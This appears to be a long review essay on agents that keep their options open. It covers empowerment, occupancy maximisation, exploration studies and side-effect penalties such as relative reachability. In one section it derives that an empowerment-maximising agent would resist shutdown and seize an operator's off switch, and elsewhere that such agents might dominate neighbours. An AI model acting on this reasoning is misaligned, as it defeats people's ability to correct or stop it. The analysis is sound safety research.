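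The forest is also an unusually simple case, because the owner clears either all of it or none. When people can choose how much to develop, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours caution more widely than economists had generally recognised, but not for people who strongly prefer to spread their benefits evenly over time. Sometimes both choices are irreversible. A power company can't recover the money it spends on cutting pollution, and it can't take back the pollution if it decides to wait, so advice to avoid irreversible steps doesn't help it choose.

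### An argument from evolution

Klyubin and colleagues recommended keeping options open for a different reason. They doubted that evolution could prepare an animal for every situation. Salge and colleagues later stated the idea as the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, which holds that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment.

In a strong version, animals actually calculate their empowerment. Salge and colleagues mention this version but don't defend it for living things, and Klyubin and colleagues think it unlikely. The weak version requires only that animals act roughly as if they had made the calculation. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that, because animals have to withstand disturbances, selection could favour those with more ways to respond. Over time, this general tendency might turn into particular drives, such as hunger, pain avoidance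 and temperature regulation. They offer this as a possible route and don't propose a biological mechanism.

Klyubin and colleagues' most relevant experiment simulated the evolution of a sensor. An agent lived on a grid with a signal source at its centre, and the signal grew weaker with distance. At each step, the agent could stay still or move one square. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors and reported only which of them received the strongest signal. They bred detector layouts for high empowerment over four steps, with a small penalty for each detector. For agents up to 11 squares from the source, the best layouts were compact blobs, which roughly tracked the agent's position relative to the source. From 12 squares outwards, without anyone having programmed the change, the best layouts were arcs, which tracked only the agent's direction from the source.

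This shows that selecting for empowerment can produce sensible sensors, but not that natural selection favours empowerment, because the experimenters made empowerment the standard for survival. Salge and colleagues propose a better test for the related claim that evolution makes organisms more empowered. Researchers could evolve simulated agents for another objective and check whether their empowerment rises anyway.

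Evidence from real animals is hard to interpret because simpler explanations often predict the same thing. For example, empowerment predicts that fish living in permanent darkness will lose their eyes, because eyes that detect no light give a fish no control it can perceive. But eyes also use energy, which would explain their loss just as well. A better test would be an animal in the dark that can produce a flash its own eyes can see. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge that selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash was useless. If only survival and reproduction matter, a flash that uses energy but helps with neither should disappear.

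The choice of horizon makes the hypothesis even harder to test. A hunt uses up a predator's time and energy, which lowers its empowerment in the short run, but a successful hunt prolongs the predator's life and raises its empowerment later. Klyubin and colleagues conclude that a long enough horizon can explain why an animal pursues particular targets. That makes the idea more general, but a researcher who can choose the horizon after watching the animal can explain both hunting and resting.

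In 2013 Salge and colleagues wrote that the work on empowerment was not yet a conclusive argument for the hypothesis. The simulations make it more than a plausible story, but they are weak evidence about animals. Even strong evidence would show only that keeping options open helped the ancestors of living animals reproduce. Whether doing so is rational for a particular agent depends on what that agent has reason to want.

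### From valuable options to many options

The forest example shows what goes wrong if an agent simply maximises the number of its options. An owner who waits will have two options later, to keep the forest or to clear it. If the land also had a hundred worthless uses, the owner would have 102 options instead of two, or about 6.7 bits instead of 1. But keeping the forest for now would still be worth 19, because the owner would never choose any of the new uses.

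Suppose instead that the owner finds one more use, which pays 20 if the forest turns out to be worthless. Keeping the forest is now worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 20 = 25. This option adds 6 to the value and only about 0.6 bits to the measure, while the hundred worthless options added nothing to the value and 5.7 bits to the measure. Kreps's first axiom is consistent with both results, since it requires only that adding items never makes a menu worse.

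Counting options also leaves out whether the agent will learn anything. The owner of the forest can keep it or clear it later whether or not they learn anything by waiting. Both cases have two options, or 1 bit, but waiting is worth 19 with learning and 15 without. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, similarly says that if ignorance "cannot be resolved then there is nothing to be gained by delay".

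A company that waits to invest gives up income in the meantime, but it can still make more on average than by investing now. Fisher discusses a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose a widget sells for 10 this year, and from next year the price will be either 15 or 5 for good, with equal chance. The interest rate is 10%. A factory built now brings in 110 on average, counting later income at its present value. If the factory costs 70 to build, building now makes the company 40 on average. If the company waits a year, it will build only if the price rises, for a profit of 95. The chance of that is one in two, so waiting is worth about 43 in today's money, and the company should wait.

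If the factory costs only 60, building now yields 50 and waiting yields about 48, so the company should build at once. Because a mistake would cost less, avoiding it is no longer worth losing a year's income. Waiting still leaves the company with the same two options as before, to build or not to build. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* also notes that an opportunity may go away. People who delay a good action don't always get to take it later on similar terms.

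### Knowing nothing about future goals

Defenders of counting can reply that the agents in these examples know too much. The owner knows that the forest will be worth 30 or 0, and the company knows its possible prices. Klyubin and colleagues offered empowerment only as a first guess, for an agent that doesn't yet know its goals and so can't do these calculations. The instrumental convergence thesis relies on a similar idea.

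This reply is reasonable, and Kreps's formula shows one case where it is exactly right. Suppose there are as many possible tastes as items, and each taste gives a score of 1 to a different item and 0 to all the others. Then the value of a menu is the number of items on it. An agent that counts its options therefore acts as if it will want exactly one of them, with each equally likely. The same was true in the hall of three rooms when a prize was equally likely to be at any of the 21 end-states.

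Another way to model ignorance is to give each end-state a value drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the agent learns these values after it enters a room and then picks the best end-state, a room with n end-states is worth n/(n + 1) on average.

| Room | End-states | Bits | Chance of getting a single prize | Average worth of the best end-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
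| Study | 4 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Workshop | 16 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

In both models, the room with the most end-states has the highest value, so counting end-states ranks the rooms correctly. But moving from the study to the workshop raises the value by 0.57 if there is a single prize and by only 0.14 if the values are independent, so an agent can't tell from the count how much to give up for the extra options.

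The disagreement matters even more when the agent's options depend on chance. Nehring (1999) studied such choices, in which the same action can lead to different menus. Suppose the agent can either enter the study or let a coin toss send it to the cell or the workshop. Both choices give 2 bits of empowerment on average. With a single prize, the toss is about twice as good as the study (0.40 to 0.19), but with independent values, the study is better (0.80 to 0.72). So an agent that knows nothing about its future goals still needs some assumption about them, and average empowerment, which rates the two choices equally, matches neither of the two used here.

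Both models also assume that each end-state is a separate possibility. If the workshop's 16 end-states are 16 places to stand beside the same bench, all equally good or bad, then the workshop is worth 0.50 on average in the second model, no more than the cell, and the study is the best choice. If someone instead counts rooms and considers the prize equally likely to be in any of the three, the workshop's chance of holding it drops from 16 in 21 to 1 in 3. Counting end-states and counting rooms are both meant to assume nothing about where the prize is, yet they lead to different answers.

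Klyubin and colleagues recognized this difficulty and asked whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. It is different only if the feeling in the hands counts as well as the visible page. They count whatever differences the agent's own sensors register. But someone still has to decide how fine those sensors are. In the simulation of a pole on a cart, the researchers divided the pole's angle into 101 equal ranges, and a finer or coarser division would have given different numbers of bits.

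Whether a loss is irreversible similarly depends on how we describe it. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Nobody can bring back a particular tree, but an owner who replants may get back a forest that serves the same purposes. Whether felling the tree closes off an option depends on whether those purposes require that tree.

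The defenders' case is strongest for animals. Klyubin and colleagues expect sensors to degenerate over generations if they bring no advantage, so the differences an animal can perceive are likely to be ones that have mattered for survival. Counting the outcomes an animal can tell apart would then use a great deal of information about what is worth having, even though the formula contains no values. A robot's sensors have no such history, so they would carry this information only if its designer chose them with its likely tasks in mind.

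Complete ignorance is also uncommon. The forest's owner didn't know whether it would be worth 30 or 0, but did know that a hundred of its possible uses were worthless, and a count of options leaves out that knowledge.

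## What does an agent do when open options are all it wants?

Researchers can study an agent that maximises its options without first settling whether doing so is rational. They can give it no task, reward it only for its open options, and observe what it does.

The first such agents acted in very small environments, where they moved through mazes, balanced pendulums and pushed boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. In an empty room, an empowerment-maximising agent goes to the middle, where the walls block the fewest moves. An agent controlling a pendulum swings it upright and keeps adjusting to hold it there.

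The agents described so far could change little besides their own position. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put agents in a world they could rebuild, made of blocks, as in the computer game Minecraft. On each turn, an agent could move, pick up a block, put one down, destroy the one it was carrying or do nothing. To choose, it simulated each action, ran 1,000 random sequences of 15 further steps from the result, and counted the different positions where those sequences ended. It then took the action with the highest count.

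Salge and colleagues ran this same program in three bodies. One could climb a single block, one couldn't climb, and one could fly. Each started on top of five layers of earth, in a space three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, and acted for 1,000 turns. The climber usually dug down and then used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels. The flyer cleared out the blocks in the middle, which only got in its way. The agent that couldn't climb mostly stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got out of a hole. The climber and the flyer each made a world that offered more options to its own body than to the other's.

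In a second test, a stream of deadly lava separated the agent from the larger part of its world. Nearly every agent immediately picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. The program contained no goal of building a bridge or getting to the other side. The agent only compared the states one move ahead, but holding a block increased the number of positions it could reach within 15 steps, and so did placing the block on the lava.

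### Gathering and spending options in Crafter

The block-world agents had a perfect model of their world. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained agents that had to learn what they could do, in worlds with far too many reachable states to count.

The method uses two policies. The skill policy receives a random code and acts on it. A separate network then predicts the code from the state where the skill began and a later state. The skill policy receives more reward when the prediction is good, so it learns to make different codes lead to recognisably different results. The quality of the predictions from a given state, averaged over eight random codes, estimates that state's empowerment. The second policy, the gathering policy, receives this estimate as its reward, so it gathers options.

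In each episode, the gathering policy acts for the first 100 steps. Then a randomly chosen skill takes over.

Ji and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a game where a player collects materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights. The game lists 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, and the agents never received any reward for them. Over five training runs, they unlocked 7 to 8 per episode. With the same amount of training, the best earlier agent exploring without rewards unlocked about 5.5. That earlier agent didn't maximise empowerment, though. Ji and colleagues ran older empowerment methods only on robot tasks, where those agents often barely moved.

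The number of achievements is also only loosely related to empowerment. A variant with a different training signal unlocked more than 9 achievements, but its internal scores no longer estimated empowerment. The achievements show that the agents learned to do many things, but not that more empowerment means more achievements.

In one episode, the gathering policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, mine stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy. Agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, and at night they built shelters from plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

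The main pictures of these behaviours each come from a single training run. Ji and colleagues also show agents building in the other four runs, but they selected those episodes. The pictures are good evidence that the agents can build shelters, but we can infer little from them about how often this happens.

To keep the agents from gaining empowerment by harming themselves, Ji and colleagues scored them only on their inventory, which is 12 of the 1,345 numbers they observe. This makes it less surprising that the agents gather materials, since rewarding them for control over their inventory gives them an obvious reason to fill it. Fighting off enemies is more impressive, because the score doesn't include enemies or health.

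The variables an agent is scored on can greatly change its behavior. Ji and colleagues tested a four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When they scored it on all 42 numbers describing its body and the ball, it walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there. When they scored it only on the ball's position, it went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions.

### Agents that have to use their options

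Agents built on the maximum occupancy principle behave differently, because they get no reward for an option until they take it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put several kinds of agent in a building with four rooms and food in a corner of each. Moving used energy, and an agent that ran out died. The empowerment-maximiser went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. The occupancy-maximiser wandered through all four rooms and visited every square, unless the food provided very little energy. When its own energy ran low, it went straight to food.

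The same difference appeared with a pole on a cart. The empowerment-maximiser kept the pole close to upright, while the occupancy-maximiser swung it from side to side without reaching the 36-degree angle that would end the trial.

In a third environment, a cat chased a mouse that had to leave its shelter to eat. The occupancy-maximising mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran to the unguarded food. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive also learned to do this, but it went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

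*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares occupancy and empowerment with active inference when food is uncertain. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent seeks the states it prefers and observations that reduce its uncertainty. The agents were tested in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The food came and went at random, and an agent could tell whether a source had any only by standing on it.

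Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tuned the active inference agent so that it lived about as long as the occupancy-maximiser. The occupancy-maximiser travelled between the two sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps, while the active inference agent did so 3.8 times. The empowerment-maximiser found one source and stayed near it.

That last result is weaker than it looks because the empowerment-maximiser planned only five steps ahead. The two sources are eight steps apart, so from one corner it couldn't take the other into account. Planning ten steps ahead would have meant checking almost 10 million action sequences from every state, instead of 3,125. The comparison shows what empowerment does at a horizon short enough to compute in practice, and a longer horizon might well change the result.

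*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) stresses that empowerment leaves out variety that comes from chance. An occupancy-maximiser values that variety if the weight β is above zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave such an agent a pet that moved at random and a lever that opened and closed the pet's fence. The agent left the fence open about half the time with β at zero, but nearly all the time with β at one, so the pet could roam.

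Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But they also found that a higher β drew agents into a room where their actions had random results, unless the agents looked far enough ahead to account for their need to find food. The agent seems to have valued the pet as a source of randomness, which an inanimate object might have provided just as well.

### Shutdown as the worst outcome

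Permanent shutdown is an absorbing state, so its empowerment is zero bits. Empowerment is never negative, so no state can rank below shutdown. If an agent's reward at each step is its empowerment in bits, and its discount factor is 0.99, keeping a tenth of a bit forever gives a discounted total of 10, while shutdown gives 0. The agent would therefore give up nearly all its options to avoid shutdown. It would be indifferent only if the alternative also left it permanently without control.

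An off switch that someone else controls lowers such an agent's empowerment even before anyone presses it. Suppose the agent is in the workshop, with its 16 end-states, and a person switches it off one time in four, whatever it does. Its choice then matters only three times in four, so its empowerment falls from 4 bits to 3. Disabling the switch would restore the fourth bit. Taking control of the switch would raise empowerment to about 4.09 bits, because shutdown would become a seventeenth outcome that the agent could choose. An agent that only maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to take the switch from the person and then never use it.

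Experiments by Salge and colleagues confirmed part of this. They let lava spread across a block world from the corner opposite the agent, and in about 50 trials no agent died. Most put down a block at the level of the lava and stood on it. Others dug a cave and sealed the entrance above them, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. Some of the islands were a single block, and an agent on one of these did nothing more, since it had very few options there and stepping off would have left it with none.

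The agents in Crafter similarly learned to survive without any reward for it. But none of these experiments included an off switch or a person who might press one, so resistance to an operator follows from the definition but has not yet been observed.

The derivation also has limits. If someone will restart the agent later, shutdown isn't an absorbing state, and the agent loses only the options it would have had while it was off. An agent with a short horizon may also fail to anticipate shutdown. The agents in the spreading lava hardly reacted until the lava began to cut off the paths they were sampling.

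Not every agent without a task avoids death automatically. Active inference agents try to keep an accumulated penalty low, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had to choose how much dying would add to it. When they chose zero, most versions of the agent ranked near-starvation above a full store of energy. Empowerment and occupancy avoid this problem because they give death the lowest possible score.

### Options that an agent never uses

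Using an option often closes others. In the workshop, sitting down does this, so an agent whose reward at every step is its empowerment will never sit down.

Salge and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour in the agent that couldn't climb. It could move between at most nine positions on the surface, but much of its score came from underground positions it could have reached by digging. It didn't dig, because digging would have trapped it. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed alternative, sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent could get back.

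Ji and colleagues' robots behaved similarly. The four-legged robot stayed in the middle of the arena. A robot gripper moved behind some blocks, where it could push them in several directions, and waited. It started pushing when the skill policy took over, a switch that Ji and colleagues had programmed. Nothing in the gathering policy's reward encouraged handing over control.

A pure maximiser should still use up resources, but only when doing so gives it more options than it loses. The climber used its blocks to build staircases, and the Crafter agents turned wood into tools. In both cases, the agents gained more options than they gave up.

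Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that an agent might get stuck in a different way, on a switch with many settings, because it is easy to control and the results are immediate. A dial with 1,000 settings offers about 10 bits, far more than the workshop, so an agent that found one would have little reason to leave. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Belikov suggests that limited energy would force the agent to leave occasionally to recharge. The empowerment-maximiser in the four rooms did roughly that, but it always returned to the same kind of spot.

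The experiments show these agents keeping their options open. They don't show whether the agents would take resources that others need, because none of them had to compete for materials.

### Unpredictable neighbours

Other agents can reduce an agent's empowerment just by being hard to predict. Suppose the two lamp buttons from the earlier example work perfectly, but after one press in ten, at random, a neighbour changes the colour. The agent's empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53, as it did with the faulty buttons. If the neighbour changed the colour after every press, empowerment would stay at 1 bit because the agent could predict the change.

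The agent can recover the missing 0.47 bits by moving away, by stopping the neighbour, or by making the neighbour more regular. Belikov similarly argues that an agent in a group can keep its empowerment high if the others are regular or submissive, and that agents that each seek their own empowerment may end up competing with or dominating one another. However, the neighbour's unpredictability reduces the agent's empowerment only if it interferes, so a neighbour who wanders about at random without touching the lamp does not reduce it.

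There is some experimental evidence on the first two responses. Salge and colleagues had earlier studied unpredictable agents as a source of noise, and saw that noise as a motive for avoiding them. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) studied agents that couldn't get away from each other. Each agent treats the others' possible actions as noise that interferes with its own control. The program adjusts each agent's mix of actions in turn until no agent could gain by changing its own mix, and then each agent acts to raise its own empowerment.

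One test used two motorised pendulums with an elastic tendon connecting their tips. Each agent's empowerment score depended only on control over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to reach the upright position and hold it, while the tendon restricted the weaker one. When the motors were of similar strength, both pendulums could stand upright at once, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum.

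So an agent can gain bits of empowerment by dominating a neighbour. It's less clear that the stronger agent restrained the weaker one for that reason. A pendulum on its own also moves to the upright position, and here the tendon would then have restrained the weaker agent. Shah and colleagues also had one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. With this help, the other agent could get upright even when its motors were too weak to do so alone.

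Their other test used a flock of 125 agents that moved at a constant speed and tended to turn the same way as their neighbours. Without further control, the flock lined up, and the agents' average empowerment over their own headings fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Average empowerment stayed much higher, and no single agent took charge.

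The closest example of making neighbours predictable came from a flock of 100 in which Shah and colleagues programmed 99 agents to maximise the empowerment of a single leader. Those agents lined up with each other, the leader moved against them, and its empowerment rose. But no agent in these experiments made its neighbours more regular for its own benefit, so that consequence has still only been derived from theory.

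## Is keeping options open a good and safe way to explore?

An agent explores when it tries things to find out what they do. If it only repeats what has worked before, it may never discover anything better, so designers often give it a bonus for exploring in addition to its task reward. Empowerment is one candidate for that bonus. Safety researchers have also used the goal of keeping options open to limit exploration, so that an agent doesn't ruin something while it learns. Keeping options open could work well for one of these purposes and badly for the other.

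### Rewarding control or rewarding learning

Most exploration bonuses reward an agent for encountering something it doesn't yet know. A novelty bonus rewards it for reaching states it has rarely visited. A curiosity bonus often rewards surprise, measured by how badly the agent predicted what came next. An information-gain bonus rewards observations by how much they improve the agent's model of the world. In a predictable world, these bonuses shrink as the agent learns, which pushes it to explore elsewhere.

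Rewards for novelty or surprise can fail when the world contains noise. If a television shows random static, nearly every picture is new and unpredictable, so an agent with such a reward may watch it forever. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, describe this "noisy TV" problem and recommend empowerment partly because it avoids the problem. If the agent's buttons don't affect the static, its empowerment is zero no matter how many pictures appear.

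The dial with 1,000 settings is the opposite case. A curious agent loses interest once it knows what the settings do, but the dial remains just as empowering. Belikov gives two similar examples. A robot with a notebook can earn the reward by writing random symbols, because the page always shows which symbols it chose. Two agents can earn it by exchanging meaningless messages, as long as the replies are predictable. Other information-based rewards have this problem too. Belikov doubts that changing the agent alone can solve it and suggests combining several kinds of reward.

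Empowerment can reward learning indirectly, as it did when the agent in the T-shaped maze looked at the cue. But that agent could expect a gain from looking only because it already knew the cue was informative. Empowerment gives an agent no particular reason to look inside a closed box if the agent has no idea what boxes contain, whereas a novelty bonus does.

Yiu and colleagues see a much closer link, arguing that an agent that learns an accurate causal model of the world necessarily becomes more empowered, and that seeking empowerment leads to a better causal model. This is plausible for sticks, switches and pedals, where learning what causes what means learning what one can change, but less so for their own example of the moon and the tides. They say we could in principle change the tides by moving the moon, but no actual agent can do that. An agent that sought only control would therefore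 have no reason to learn about the moon, unless the tides affected something it could control, such as when to launch a boat.

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tried to settle a version of this dispute by experiment. Some researchers had argued that empowerment doesn't motivate an agent to improve its model, while others had argued that an agent can't control its future without a good model. Massari and colleagues trained two networks to predict an agent's next observation, and gave only one of them the agent's action as input. The agent's bonus was the difference between the networks' errors, which is large when actions strongly affect what the agent observes next. A second agent received a bonus for observations that were hard to compress, a sign of novelty, and a third received no bonus.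 All three received a reward for reaching a goal.

The results varied across three small grid worlds, with ten training runs per agent in each:

| World | No bonus | Novelty bonus | Empowerment-style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| A key and a locked door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| A corridor with a key behind a door | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

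The numbers are the average steps the agent took to solve the task reliably, counting a run that never succeeded as 10 million steps. The empowerment-style bonus helped a lot in the first world and slightly in the third. In the second, the differences weren't statistically significant. This is some evidence that a reward for control can help an agent explore. But the bonus matches empowerment only under three assumptions. Also, while both networks are still learning, the gap between their errors may partly reflect which one has learned faster.

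### Do people explore this way?

People explore unfamiliar places far more efficiently than most learning programs, so several groups have checked whether people seek empowerment. The largest study, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), covers 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, who made about 4.7 million attempts to combine elements. A player begins with water, fire, earth and air, and combines elements in pairs to make as many as 720 things. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The game gives no outside reward, yet players tried 158 combinations on average.

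Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help make. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to one. Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate what a player might expect based on the words' meanings. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have chosen.

Players preferred combinations with more expected empowerment (a regression coefficient of 0.38, where zero means no relation) and elements they had used less often (0.22). They were also more likely to keep playing after making an empowering element (0.41). Success itself made them slightly more likely to stop, perhaps because they liked to end on a success.

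A combination has to work before it can empower anyone, so players might just be looking for combinations that work. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the coefficient fell to 0.08. That analysis used the game's real combinations instead of players' estimated expectations, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the wish to find combinations that work may explain much of players' apparent preference for empowerment.

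In a follow-up experiment, they paid 97 people to play a smaller version of the game and 98 others to play a copy with scrambled pictures and meaningless names. The same combinations worked in both. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 with the ordinary names and −0.05 with the meaningless ones, where only the preference for less-used elements remained. People seem to seek empowerment when they already know enough to guess how to get it, so empowerment doesn't explain well how they begin to explore somewhere truly unfamiliar.

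Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, studied 24 adults and 26 children who played Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players had no assigned goal and saw no score. The researchers used the record of play to calculate the variety of states each player visited, the information they gained, and the empowerment they experienced. People who unlocked more achievements also had higher variety and empowerment, but not reliably higher information gain. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily.

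Lidayan and colleagues suggest that artificial agents might therefore seek variety first and control later. They haven't tested this, because they didn't train an agent on empowerment. The correlation also comes partly from the measures themselves. They added up empowerment over all states and gave untried actions a low value, so a player who had done more things would tend to score higher, whatever the motive. Crafter's achievements also mark the meaningful changes that a player can control, so they already measure something close to empowerment.

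Another possible explanation from the same data is that good explorers set themselves goals. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough for their speech to be analysed, those who more often stated a goal, such as needing meat, also unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). The sample is very small, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

Yiu and colleagues separated control from variety by showing 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that made stars. The first always made stars of the same size. The second made a small, medium or large star depending on which slot the player used. The third made stars of random sizes. Only the second machine offered both variety and control, and so had high empowerment.

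When asked which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the empowering one, and about 7% of adults and 20% of children chose the random one. When asked which they would keep to play with, 59% of adults still chose the empowering one, but the children split almost evenly among the three.

In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine controlled either size or brightness while the other feature varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. So both groups can recognise control and use it. But people need control to complete a task whether or not they value it for itself. The question about play is closer to exploration without a goal, and the children showed no clear preference for empowerment when answering it.

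Studies of babies are more favourable. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s in which researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib, and babies as young as three months kicked to make it move. In related experiments, babies seemed to enjoy the control itself. They kept making lights or mobiles respond while hardly looking at them, and they smiled when their movements reliably had an effect but not when the effect happened regardless of what they did.

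### Exploring only where there is a way back

None of this makes exploration safe. Many exploration methods favour states the agent has rarely visited, and their guarantees assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that few physical systems meet this assumption. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't take off again.

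Their answer is to let the agent explore only while it can probably get home. Suppose somebody may recall the agent at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets from S_T back to its home state) ≥ δ

The probability also averages over the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. With δ = 0.9, the helicopter must have at least a 90% chance of landing safely when its operator recalls it.

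The same action can be safe in one plan and unsafe in another, so we can't simply give the agent a list of safe places or actions. Suppose a helicopter has a 5% chance of crashing on each flight. One flight meets the 90% standard, but the helicopter has only about a 36% chance of surviving twenty.

The definition also requires a single return policy that works well enough given what the agent knows. Knowing that a way back exists is not enough. Suppose a cave has two passages, one leading out and the other into a pit, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the exit. The agent knows there is a way out, but it has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

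Finding out whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is much faster to check. At each step, their program finds the best way home from every state under a cautious estimate of the probabilities. It then chooses the most informative exploration plan that meets the safety level, takes one step and updates its probability estimates. In their simulations, including exploration of Martian terrain, the program explored better than ordinary methods because those got stuck.

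Later agents learned how to return to typical starting states instead of calculating it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes agents that train a separate reset policy to do this and avoid actions that would make returning too difficult. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds human help, which the agent can request or the system can call for when it detects that the agent is stuck. This makes some mistakes recoverable, since someone can pick up a robot that has fallen over, but it doesn't repair any damage the fall caused.

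A strict rule that the agent must always be able to return home can also prevent it from doing anything useful. All three doors in the hall example are one-way, so an agent that must be able to return to the hall can never enter a room. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the similar example of an agent that must always be able to restore its starting state, and so can't break an egg even if someone badly wants an omelette.

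### Charging for lost options

A penalty is more flexible than a rule, because a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it. Krakovna and colleagues, who wrote that paper, subtract β × d from the agent's reward, where β is a weight that the designer chooses and d is the damage. They define relative reachability as

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the agent's current state, s′ is the baseline state it is compared with, and |S| is the number of states. The sum runs over every state x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is the probability that the agent ever gets from s to x if it acts in the way most likely to get there.

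Suppose there are ten states and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline. If it does something that makes four of them unreachable, each adds 1 to the sum and the other six add nothing, so the penalty is 4/10 = 0.4. If only one state becomes unreachable, the penalty is 0.1. A test of whether the agent can return to its starting state would give both actions the maximum penalty of 1 if that state was among those lost, so an agent judged by this test has no reason to prefer breaking one vase to breaking a hundred.

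The hall shows the same difference. It has 25 states in all: the hall itself, three rooms and 21 end-states. If the baseline is to stay in the hall, the penalties are:

| What the agent does | States it can no longer reach | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty for losing the starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enters the workshop | 8 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Enters the study | 20 | 0.80 | 1 |
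| Enters the cell | 23 | 0.92 | 1 |

With β = 10, the agent would enter the workshop for any task worth more than 3.2, but would need a reward of more than 9.2 to enter the cell.

Relative reachability also differs from a penalty on lost empowerment. If an action makes four states unreachable and four new ones reachable, the number of reachable states stays the same, and so does empowerment in a world without randomness. Relative reachability is still 0.4, because the new states don't offset the lost ones.

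Much depends on the baseline against which lost options are measured. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. A robot has to cross the room, and it can do so just as quickly whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer's meal counts as damage because it can't be undone, and in their simulation the robot took the sushi away.

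Comparing the world with how it would be if the robot had never acted removes this incentive, since the customer would have eaten anyway, but it creates another. Suppose the robot is rewarded for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt and break. The vase would have broken without the robot, so keeping it intact continues to count as a deviation. Under some versions of the penalty, the simulated robot rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

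The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the robot has rescued the vase, the next comparison starts from a world where the vase is safe, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the robot puts it on the belt, the program simulates what would happen if the robot did nothing after either choice.

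Relative reachability with this baseline avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi and vase worlds, and in a box world where a robot had to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. A penalty based only on returning to the baseline state failed in the box world with every baseline, because even the careful push was irreversible.

### Preserving goals and future tasks

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, develops a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. It compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals, instead of which states it could reach. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

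R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the actual task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals and could earn 10 for each if it did nothing now. Knocking down a wall would lower the first to 4 and raise the second to 12. The changes are 6 and 2, and dividing their sum by 20 gives 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the agent would lose 0.2 from its task reward.

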